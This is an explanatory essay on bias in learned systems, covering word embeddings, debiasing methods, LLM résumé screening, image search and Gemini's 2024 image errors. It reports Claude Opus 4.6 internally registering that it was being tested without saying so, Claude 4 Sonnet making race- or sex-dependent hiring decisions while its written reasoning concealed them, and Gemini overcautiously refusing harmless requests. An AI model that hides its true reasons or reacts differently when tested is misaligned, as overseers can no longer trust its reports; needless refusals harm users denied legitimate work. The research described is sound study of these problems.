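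Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although the model had not written this. The researchers had to confirm such findings with other methods because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. Lindsey's team already uses tools of this kind to monitor models but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

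## Word associations learned from text: stereotype and statistic

A program that learns from text learns about society as well as language. People write about nurses in much the same contexts as they write about women, and most nurses are women. An association between the two is therefore both a stereotype and a rough statistic. This raises the second dilemma, which is whether to correct an output that is biased but matches society. Researchers began to argue about this in 2016 in relation to word embeddings, which are simpler than today's large language models.

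### Turning words into numbers

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, often about 300 of them. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, without being given definitions, by looking at which other words occur near each word. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "doctor" and "physician", get similar lists. Developers have used embeddings for web search, reading CVs and judging whether a review is positive.

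Each list is a vector, an arrow in a space with 300 dimensions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For arrows of length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

The differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can work out by arithmetic that man is to king as woman is to queen. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied the same arithmetic to a popular embedding trained on Google News, where many of the writers were professional journalists. It produced the analogy in their paper's title, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, as well as "father is to doctor as mother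 is to nurse".

"Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", so counting phrases would link "nurse" more strongly to "male". The difference probably arises because writers seldom mention what readers will assume. An embedding draws on all the contexts in which "nurse" appears, and places the word closer to "female".

### Comparing the associations with people and with jobs

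Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested whether an embedding contains the associations that psychologists find in people. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test, in which people pair concepts and respond faster when the two seem alike to them. The researchers replaced response time with the cosine. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, such as female and male terms, the association is

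s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

If "nurse" had an average cosine of 0.30 with the female terms and 0.22 with the male ones, its score would be the difference, 0.08. To compare two groups of words, such as flowers and insects, the researchers took the difference between the groups' average scores and divided it by the standard deviation of all the scores. The result is an effect size, and by convention 0.8 is large.

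| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European-American names with pleasant words, African-American names with unpleasant ones | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
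| Male terms with science, female terms with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The embedding, trained on 840 billion words from the web, showed every stereotype that Caliskan and colleagues tested. They warn against comparing the two columns directly, because one measures people and the other measures words.

They also tested names from a hiring experiment in which economists had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 identical résumés under different names. Résumés with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer than those with African-American names. In the embedding, the European-American names were also closer to pleasant words.

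The researchers then compared the embedding with official statistics. They scored how much closer the words for 50 occupations, such as "technician" and "scientist", were to female terms than to male ones. These scores had a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship) with the percentage of women in each job in the United States in 2015. For 50 first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the 1990 census was 0.84.

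A correlation of 0.90 means that a straight line accounts for about 81% of the variation in the scores. But it can't show whether the text exaggerates the differences between jobs, because doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The result is strong evidence that the embedding puts jobs in roughly the right order, from mostly male to mostly female, but it is no evidence about any individual applicant.

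### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues developed a way to remove gender from words that should be neutral. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. One direction accounted for most of the variation in these differences. They represent it by an arrow of length 1, written g. The correction replaces a neutral word's vector w with

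w − (w · g)g

and then rescales the result to length 1. The dot product w · g measures how far the word points along the gender direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

In two dimensions, let the horizontal axis be gender, so that g = (1, 0). Suppose "she" is at (0.8, 0.6), "he" at (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8).

1. Before the correction, the cosine of "nurse" with "she" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. With "he" it is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.
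2. The gender component of "nurse" is w · g = 0.6.
3. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling.
4. The cosine of "nurse" is now 0.6 with both "she" and "he".

In this small example, every neutral word would end up on the vertical axis, but in a real 300-dimensional embedding, the other 299 dimensions would still separate "nurse" from "carpenter".

The method needs a list of words to leave alone, since "mother" should stay female. The team used dictionary definitions and its own judgement to choose 218 such words, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million terms. Some choices were awkward, such as "nursing", which can mean breastfeeding as well as a profession open to everyone.

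A further step makes pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical apart from gender, so that "babysit" is equally close to both. This loses a difference in meaning, because to "grandfather" a regulation is to exempt existing cases from it, and "grandmother" has no such meaning. The researchers also offer a milder version that keeps more of the original distances between words, but it removed less of the bias.

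To measure the effect, they had a program generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he", and ten American crowdworkers judged each one. At least half the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the correction and in 6% after it. The program had completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and after the correction it chose "physician". Appropriate pairs such as ovarian and prostate cancer remained. Performance hardly changed. On two tests of whether related words are close together, the scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and on a standard set of analogies the score stayed at 57.0.

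These tests suggest that the correction barely reduces performance, but none of them measures how well the embedding reflects which jobs women do. After the full correction, each job word is as close to "she" as to "he", and the same is true of the other matched pairs. A score built from those pairs would be zero for every occupation, so it would no longer contain the information behind the 0.90 correlation. Whether this counts as a loss of performance depends on what the embedding is used for.

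### What the correction left behind

The correction left gender information in the embedding. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined this embedding and another from 2018, whose developers had tried to confine gender to a single number during training. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before correction, half male and half female, and had a program sort them into two clusters without giving it any gender information. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested whether it could predict which gender 4,000 others had originally been associated with, where guessing would be right half the time.

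| Test | Bolukbasi's method: before | After | 2018 method: standard embedding | Corrected embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier identifies original gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The correction moved each word relative to "he" and "she", but most neutral words stayed about as close to one another as before. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that learned from past hiring to avoid one of these words could therefore avoid the others too. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure bias, and that removing it mostly hides the bias.

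Their percentages probably overstate how much stereotype remained. The researchers chose the most strongly gendered of the supposedly neutral words, including "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding". Any useful embedding would group those words together because of what they mean. Even so, the classifier worked on thousands of words with high accuracy, which is good evidence that subtracting one direction does not remove all gender information from an embedding.

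### Whether to correct the embedding

Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge the view that because an embedding only reflects society, people should correct society instead. They reply that less biased software could help in a small way and should at least not amplify the bias. Their example is a search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, where the directory had 127 nearly identical pages. Because the embedding puts computing terms closer to male names, a search engine that uses it could rank John's page above Mary's. The scarcity of women in the field would then make the women already in it harder to find. Hellström and colleagues use the term inherited bias for bias that passes in this way from one learned tool to the systems that use it. Researchers have used image search to study the separate question of whether biased output also changes what viewers believe.

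Translation shows how an accurate association can produce inaccurate output. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". In a 2016 draft of their paper, Caliskan and colleagues reported that Google Translate used "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse when translating from Turkish. Across the 50 occupations, it used "he" for most and "she" for about a quarter, and the gender scores from the embedding almost perfectly predicted which. If 40% of the people in a job are women, a translator that always picks the likelier pronoun will describe everyone in that job as a man, so its output matches society less well than the association did.

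The same draft nevertheless argues against correcting embeddings, because "eliminating bias is eliminating information". A historian using old job advertisements to work out whether men or women did a job would need the associations that a résumé screener should ignore. Ideas of prejudice also change over time and differ between cultures, so a fixed correction would go out of date. The draft asks, for example, who should decide whether the stigma that language attaches to mental illness is a prejudice to remove. It also warns, three years before Gonen and Goldberg's tests, that prejudice can return through proxies (other words that carry the same information).

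Caliskan and colleagues would leave what a program has learned about the world unchanged and control how it acts on that knowledge. People can know a stereotype and still choose to behave fairly, and the draft proposes building AI that can similarly follow explicit rules. The main text of the published version drops most of the criticism of debiasing but keeps the advice to specify acceptable behaviour. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan also advises against trying to "sanitize or eliminate" the biases in language.

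The two teams disagree less than this suggests. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that someone might want the original embedding for a special purpose, and Caliskan and colleagues accept in their draft that a college may put fairness above predictive accuracy in admissions. The teams disagree about what a developer should get by default. A corrected embedding offers some protection when a developer never thinks about bias. Rules for each use preserve more information, but somebody has to write them, and Caliskan and colleagues concede in the draft that they have no straightforward algorithm for this. Gonen and Goldberg's results weaken the case for relying on the corrected embedding, since a developer who trusts the label "debiased" may not check the system's final decisions.

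### Base rates and unfair beliefs

Philosophers have debated a similar choice for human minds. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, begins with an example from a training text for CIA analysts. A pilot reports an attack by a Cambodian fighter. In tests, the pilot identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. Out of 100 fighters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. So a report of a Cambodian fighter is right in only 12 cases out of 29, or 41%. Anyone who ignores the base rate will be too confident in such a report.

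Gendler's second example is about the historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. She was wrong to take him for an attendant, but her assumption was consistent with the base rate, because nearly all the attendants were Black and Franklin, the club's first Black member, was still one of very few.

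Gendler concludes from such cases that people living in a society structured by racial categories they reject face a dilemma. They can fail to learn some true facts about how groups differ, and so make worse judgements. Or they can learn these facts and spend mental effort controlling the associations that come with them. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* quotes her conclusion that such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable". Correcting an embedding resembles her first option, and controlling how a program uses an uncorrected one resembles the second.

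In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu argues that morality and good reasoning do not conflict here. On her view, how much evidence a belief needs can depend on the moral stakes. Odds that would justify a guess about whose umbrella is in the hall might not justify believing that a man is a servant because he is Black. The woman at the club would then have had too little evidence for her belief, and she could have avoided it without being any less rational. Other philosophers accept a more moderate version, in which the evidence needed depends on the moral stakes of acting on the belief.

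Georgi Gardiner replies that evidence alone should settle what people believe. Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020) summarises her argument that racist beliefs are irrational because they lack evidence or rest on statistical mistakes, and not because they are immoral. Franklin's case gives her some support, because the woman used the base rate and ignored better evidence. He wore a suit, and he told her that all the attendants were in uniform. If the building held 30 Black attendants and 2 Black members, and 1% of attendants and 95% of members were out of uniform, the expected numbers out of uniform would be 0.3 attendants and 1.9 members. The chance that a Black man in a suit was an attendant would then be about 14%.

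This reply works less well when no better evidence is available. The lender in the first section might have two applicants whose files differ only in sex, and records in which women do default more often. Gardiner's principle seems to allow the lender to believe that the woman is the higher risk. The moderate view would let the lender believe that women are a higher risk on average, but would require evidence beyond that average before the lender charges her more or refuses her. The moderate view also suits software better, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether an embedding believes anything.

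The research behind Gendler's worry, described in Madva's *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, suggests that merely knowing a stereotype makes people more likely to act on it without noticing. Another reply to that worry is that people don't call to mind everything they have learned, and they can arrange their surroundings so that a stereotype is less likely to come up. For example, an employer can remove names from applications without asking anyone to forget a statistic. Puddifoot (2019) describes a drawback of responding in an egalitarian way, which is that a person may make judgements that don't reflect how traits are distributed. This drawback is small when the trait has nothing to do with the decision, and larger when, say, a doctor is considering a disease that is more common in one group.

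### Language models that screen job applicants

Large language models also represent text as long lists of numbers, which change as the model processes each word. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used the geometry of these lists to correct bias in models that decide whom to interview. They gave each model the same résumés under names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

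In a simple test with little information about the employer, the instructions worked and the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. Every clear gap favoured Black applicants over White ones or women over men. The racial gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

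Gaps of this size could matter legally as well as morally. If a model selects 40% of applicants for interviews on average and the groups are equally large, an 11-point gap puts their selection rates at 45.5% and 34.5%. The ratio of these rates is 0.76, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule of thumb.

The gap runs in the opposite direction from the one among employers in the résumé experiment that Caliskan and colleagues cite, so the models were not simply copying that pattern. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gap, but it remained about as large after they deleted that language. They don't identify the cause. They also cite a large study that included job descriptions and found gaps of only 1 to 2 points, so the size of the bias depends on the set-up. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

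Asking the models to reason in writing did not reliably reduce bias. It removed the racial gap in the commercial models when the prompt described Meta, but the gap came back when the prompt also required a top candidate. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either, so a reader could not have spotted the bias. In one case, it accepted a résumé under the name "Tamika Williams" despite the format and military background, then rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker" partly because of them.

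The correction works much like the one for embeddings. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's internal activity for each group over a separate set of short invented scenarios, and took the direction from one average to the other. They then changed each activity vector v to

v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If men averaged 0.5 and women 0.9, every applicant's value along u would be set to 0.7. With b set to zero, the formula matches Bolukbasi's before rescaling, but zeroing the direction left some models unable to give valid answers. The researchers apply the correction for race and gender at every layer of the network and every token. This requires access to the model's internal activity, so they tested it on four open models. An employer that rents a closed model could not apply it.

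The corrected models' gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The table shows how the correction affected scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of applicants accepted in the realistic hiring test.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
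| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The objection that correction deletes true information is weak in this case. The résumés were identical, so a difference in treatment gave the employer no information about who was better qualified. The gap is also hard to defend as compensation for discrimination elsewhere, because the employer had not chosen it and two of the four instructions explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups.

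Gonen and Goldberg's warning about proxies still applies. Karvonen and Marks partly tested it by replacing applicants' names with membership of a college alumni group. The models favoured applicants linked to Georgetown or Emory less than those linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions. The correction, which the researchers had derived from other data, also greatly reduced this gap. This is better evidence than an embedding benchmark because it measures decisions. But the experiment covers only one kind of proxy, and the researchers did not test whether race could still be recovered from the models' internal activity.

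The last two columns of the table show that the correction raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but if two equally large groups are 12 points apart, raising the lower one to the level of the higher adds only 6 points to the average. The correction probably also made this model more likely to accept candidates from both groups. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to set a new cut-off and then check the gap between groups again.

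## Image search results for occupations

Most people see image search results, unlike word embeddings, so researchers can test whether skewed results change what viewers believe. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's top 100 images for each of 45 jobs with official figures for the American workforce. Women were 11% of the people in the results for "CEO", but 27% of American chief executives. The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), which gives both figures, dates the searches to July 2013 and the workforce data to 2012.

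### Three targets for one search

A search company could leave women at 11% of these results, raise their share to 27% to match the workforce, or raise it to 50%. Kay and colleagues describe a version of each option but recommend none.

The argument for leaving the results alone is that users like them. Kay and colleagues showed people sets of eight pictures with different mixes of men and women, and asked them to choose one picture for a business presentation. People were more likely to choose someone of the sex that dominates the job, even after the researchers adjusted for how professional or competent the person looked. They also rated a set higher when it showed more people of that sex than of the other. Stereotyped results therefore suit users who want an instantly recognisable picture, and companies that want satisfied users.

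The argument for showing women in 27% of the pictures is accuracy. Accurate results help students who use the pictures to learn about a career, as well as the women who already run companies but hardly appear in the results. Kay and colleagues expected users to notice little difference in quality as long as the added pictures looked equally professional.

A search engine that showed 50% women would present the job as equally open to both sexes. This would mainly benefit girls choosing a career and women whom employers might overlook. Users might rate the results lower at first, although Kay and colleagues thought this could change if people came to see the job differently. Anyone who used the pictures to judge what proportion of the job's workers are women would be misled.

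### Amplification and reflection

Output amplifies an inequality when it is more skewed than reality, and reflects it when the two match. Women make up 11% of the people in the image results and 27% of the people in the occupation. Of the 39 points between 11% and an equal split, 16 are therefore amplification and 23 are reflection. Raising women's share of the results to 27% would make them both more accurate and more equal. Raising it further would make them more equal but less accurate, so accuracy and equality conflict only above 27%.

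For nearly half of the 45 jobs studied, the share of women in the image search results was within five percentage points of their actual share of the workforce. The results for "CEO" were among the least accurate. Women were 25% of the people shown for "author" but 56% of actual authors. For "telemarketer", they were 64% of the people shown and 50% of the workforce, so a more accurate page would have shown fewer women.

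Kay and colleagues found that image search results slightly underrepresented women across jobs overall. In a job that was half female, women would make up about 45% of the people pictured (margin of error 39% to 48%). The results also seemed to exaggerate whichever sex was in the majority, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.06). The two tendencies add up in male-dominated jobs and roughly cancel out in female-dominated ones.

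A much larger study also found that the average distortion was modest. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) collected Google images for 3,495 categories of people in August 2020 and matched 685 of them to jobs in official US statistics. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the jobs averaged 0.08 in the statistics and 0.15 in the images, equivalent to 54% and 57.5% men.

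The point where amplification ends depends on which real-world figure the company uses as its benchmark. The 27% covers chief executives in general, but *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) cites a count of 30 women, or 6%, among the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If the user had those companies in mind, the 11% already overstated women's share. Other jobs have the same problem. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image generators, uses a benchmark of 46% women for "cleaner", which averages janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%).

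### Whether the pictures change beliefs

Kay and colleagues also tested the effect on viewers. They asked Americans recruited online what percentage of the people in various jobs were women. Two weeks later the same people saw search results in which the researchers had set the share of women, and then answered again. The paper does not say how many people took part. With every share written as a number from 0 to 1, the best prediction of the second answer was

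second estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × share of women shown

For someone whose first estimate of the share of women among chief executives was 27%, the formula predicts a second estimate of 29.9% after results with 11% women, 31.0% after results with 27%, and 32.6% after results with 50%. Reports of this study often mention a 7% effect. This is the weight of 0.070, which means an estimate would move by seven percentage points only if the results went from no women to all women.

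Guilbeault and colleagues compared the effects of pictures and text in an experiment with 423 Americans. Each person in one group searched Google Images for 22 jobs and uploaded a picture for each. A second group did the same with Google News, uploading descriptions instead, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each job with women or men, on the scale from −1 to 1. The average association, regardless of direction, was 0.06 stronger in the picture group than in either of the other groups, and the text group did not differ from the control group. A photograph of a doctor almost always shows the doctor's sex, which a sentence can leave out.

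The effect was small on average but much larger for some jobs. The text group rated "model" at −0.32, and the picture group rated it at −0.62. The picture group also scored higher than the control group on a test of implicit bias, and still did three days later. Guilbeault and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive because such tests are less reliable.

Pictures had much larger effects when people knew nothing about the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans mock search results for four obscure trades: chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker (a wig-maker). The people pictured for each trade were either 90% men or half men and half women. Participants then said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job. They named a woman 31% of the time after the mostly male results and 58% after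 the balanced ones.

Participants also saw pictures of a male and a female applicant for each trade and chose between them. The published test statistics imply that they hired the woman about 39% of the time after the mostly male results and 64% after the balanced ones. In two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, some sets of results showed 70% women, and participants' expectations again followed the majority in the pictures. But participants saw each set of results only once and made their choices immediately afterwards. A real employer has a CV and usually knows something about the job.

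Politics falls between these cases, since most people have a rough idea of who sits in parliament. In two experiments with 1,388 people, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation in Cross-National Political Google Searches*, compared mock search results for a legislature where either a tenth or half of the politicians shown were women. Participants who saw the male-dominated version estimated women's actual share to be about 11 points lower than those who saw the balanced one. Kay's formula would predict a difference of less than 3 points. The difference may be larger because the first experiment made everyone look at the page for at least 20 seconds, or because pictures of a named legislature can look like a sample of its members.

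### The argument from feedback

These experiments support an argument that image search should aim for more than accuracy, because accurate results can help preserve the imbalance they show. Suppose a recruiter keeps seeing results in which 27% of chief executives are women, comes to expect a chief executive to be a man, and shortlists men. Women's share of the job then stays near 27%, and the next year an accurate search engine shows the recruiter 27% again.

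The argument depends on search results following inequality in society, and some evidence suggests they do. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched for "person" in local languages from 37 countries, and again from 52 countries three months later. The results showed more men in countries that scored worse on the World Economic Forum's index of gender equality, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.50. However, about half of all people are women, so results for "person" that are 90% men, as in Hungary and Turkey, amplify inequality rather than reflect the population. The correlations also leave much of the variation between countries unexplained. Belgium's results, for example, were about 70% women.

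Experiments support the idea that pictures change people's beliefs about jobs, but the effect is small for familiar jobs. People's first estimates in Kay's study were close to the real shares, which suggests that they had learned a lot about jobs from other sources. The evidence that these beliefs affect hiring comes from hypothetical choices. In the first of Rohrbach's experiments, lower estimates of women's representation in parliament reduced ratings of women's chances of election by only 0.17 points on a scale from −5 to 5. None of these studies tested whether search results changed whom real employers hired.

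The evidence for moving from 27% to 50% has a more specific gap. Vlasceanu and Amodio compared balanced results with results that were 90% men, as did Rohrbach and colleagues. Neither team compared balanced results with results that accurately reflected an unequal job. Kay's formula allows that comparison, and it predicts that raising women's share of the pictures from 27% to 50% would raise a viewer's estimate by 1.6 points.

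Small effects could still add up because people see such pictures repeatedly. Cultivation theory, which comes from research on television, holds that repeated portrayals gradually shape what viewers believe about the world. But repetition could also have little effect if people keep seeing better evidence at work and in the news. The feedback argument is therefore a good extra reason to remove amplification, since doing so makes results more accurate anyway, but a weaker reason to show parity where it doesn't exist.

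### Replies to correcting a true picture

One objection to showing parity is that it may hide inequality that people need to see. A student who finds as many women as men in pictures of chief executives might conclude that women no longer face any obstacles, and voters who believe this have less reason to support a remedy. A careless correction can also produce falsehoods, as it did in Google Gemini's pictures of historical people.

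Balanced image results hide less of the real gender ratio from viewers who already know something about the occupation. In the first of Rohrbach's experiments, people who saw balanced results misjudged women's real share of parliament by only 0.09 points on average. In the second, they slightly overestimated it. Parity therefore concealed very little after one viewing. It would conceal more about an unfamiliar trade, because viewers would have no other information. A search engine could reduce the problem by showing the official figure beside the pictures, though this would help only people who read it.

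Another objection is that a search company has no mandate to decide what society should look like. Its users disagree about whether every job should be half female. Vlasceanu and Amodio put Google's share of the search market at over 92%, so users who dislike its choice have few alternatives. This objection is weaker against a target of 27%, because the company can take that number from official statistics without deciding what it should be.

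Leaving the results alone is also a choice. Guilbeault told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that there are ample pictures of both women and men in every occupation his team studied. A page with 11% women therefore depends on how the engine ranks pictures as well as on which pictures exist. Munson, one of Kay's co-authors, hoped that designers would at least be "making conscious choices" about this. A company could let users choose between a typical, an accurate and a balanced page, but it would still have to pick the default.

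### What search engines changed

Google changed its results for "CEO" and some other jobs after Kay's study attracted attention. In 2022, Feng and Shah reported in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* that Google and Bing had corrected the results for "CEO". According to the University of Washington, the share of women in the results now matched the workforce, so the results no longer exaggerated the gender imbalance but still reflected it.

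The correction did not extend to similar searches. When Feng and Shah searched for "CEO United States", almost everyone in the results was a man. They tested ten jobs on Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex, and found that adding a country's name changed the mix of men and women on all four. Shah compared fixing one search at a time to whack-a-mole.

Feng and Shah designed three methods that would work for any search. The simplest swaps pictures at random. A more careful version protects the most relevant pictures by giving the picture in position i, out of n, the weight

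Wᵢ = (1 − i/n) / log₂(i + 1)

The method then swaps that picture with a random one further down with probability ρ(1 − Wᵢ), where ρ sets how much shuffling to allow. With 200 pictures and ρ = 0.5, the top picture has a 0.25% chance of moving and the tenth has a 36% chance. Both methods can move pictures of women up the list, but they can't add pictures that aren't in it. The remaining method reorders the pictures until the top results match the official workforce figures. It was the only one that reduced the bias for "truck driver United States", where the bias was small to begin with.

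Image results can show the right share of women in an occupation and still portray them unfairly. Many of the women Kay and colleagues found under "construction worker" were models in skimpy costumes and hard hats. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that women in Google's images looked younger than men, although US workforce data show no systematic age difference. In their experiment with 459 people, those who uploaded a picture of a woman for a job guessed its workers' age to be 1.75 years lower, on average, than the control group did. A page of chief executives with exactly 27% women could therefore still suggest that the women are young and inexperienced. Correcting the age difference in the images would also make the results more accurate.

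### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Recent audits of Google have looked at images of politicians. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) examined searches before the 2023 Swiss elections. Women were 42.5% of the candidates on the electoral lists but about 39% of the people in the images. In August 2023, Rohrbach and colleagues searched for 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries. The results matched women's real share of seats for about half of the chambers, showed too few women for 20 and showed too many for 21. On average, Google reflected inequality in parliaments without adding to it. Rohrbach and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether it should do more than that.

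Newer audits of how jobs are depicted mostly test image generators rather than image search. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated images with labour statistics for 75 professions. The generators exaggerated men's share of stereotypically male jobs but came close to the real figures for stereotypically female ones, much as Google's search results had in 2013.

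Generators also differ widely from one another. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared images from two of them with Finnish employment statistics. The table shows the percentage of images that portrayed women.

| Jobs, by women's share of the workforce | Ideogram | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% women | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| Mostly women | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| Balanced | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| Mostly men | 34.8% | 0.0% |
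| Under 10% women | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram reflected the workforce in all five groups. DALL·E 3 showed too few women even in jobs that women dominate, so it overrepresented men in general and didn't just exaggerate stereotypes. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found a similar pattern in four versions of Stable Diffusion. Across 20 jobs, the share of women in each version's images was on average 20 to 31 percentage points below their real share. The newest version had the smallest gap, but the one before it had the largest. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 jobs when given nothing but the job's name, although women are 47% of employed Americans. Developers could add many more women to the output of generators this skewed before they had to choose between matching the workforce and showing men and women equally.

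## Google's Gemini and historically false pictures of people

Google tried to prevent this kind of skew in its Gemini chatbot, but the correction made some pictures historically false. Gemini began drawing people in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) also mentions Black Vikings. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds Asian Nazis and notes that the users had not asked for any of this.

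Gemini also often failed to draw white people when users asked for them, and conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, as Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* reports. The following week, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and promised a relaunch.

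The day after the suspension, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

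The first cause explains the pictures of soldiers, which resulted from a rule that Google had adopted for a good reason but applied too widely. The second probably explains the refusals. Only the first involves a trade-off. When a user asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, Gemini can draw one without being less accurate or less fair.

### How developers make a generator vary people

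An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions. If most of the pictures captioned "doctor" show men, it will mostly draw doctors as men. A developer can change this by adding pictures of women doctors to the training data, but someone has to find such pictures for thousands of words. It takes less work to tune the finished model, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples chosen for their variety. The easiest method is to rewrite the request before it reaches the generator, so that "a doctor" becomes "a doctor who is a South Asian woman". Raghavan mentions tuning but doesn't say whether Google also rewrote requests.

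All three methods can vary people's sex and ethnicity even when the request largely determines them. "A doctor" leaves both open, and real doctors vary in both, but the time and place in "a German soldier in 1943" leave little to vary. If a program adds one of four ethnic groups at random to every request that mentions a person, it will vary the doctors as intended but get about three in four of the soldiers wrong. It would need historical information to treat the two requests differently.

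### The skews Google wanted to avoid

Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Generative AI*, used three image generators to make about 8,000 portraits of people in 1,016 occupations. Women made up 23% of the people drawn by Midjourney, 35% by Stable Diffusion and 42% by DALL·E 2, compared with 46.8% of employed Americans. Black people made up 9%, 5% and 2% respectively, compared with 12.6% of employed Americans.

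These comparisons are rough, because the workforce figures depend on how many people work in each occupation, while the portraits give every occupation equal weight. Google Images is a better benchmark, since the researchers searched for the same occupations there. Women were 44.5% of the people in those results, so the generators were more skewed than the pictures already online. The evidence on race is weaker, because Midjourney's portraits had a higher share of Black people than the 5.4% in Google's results, and the software that classified race is unreliable. When Huang and colleagues checked it on 100 generated pictures, it got race wrong 38% of the time.

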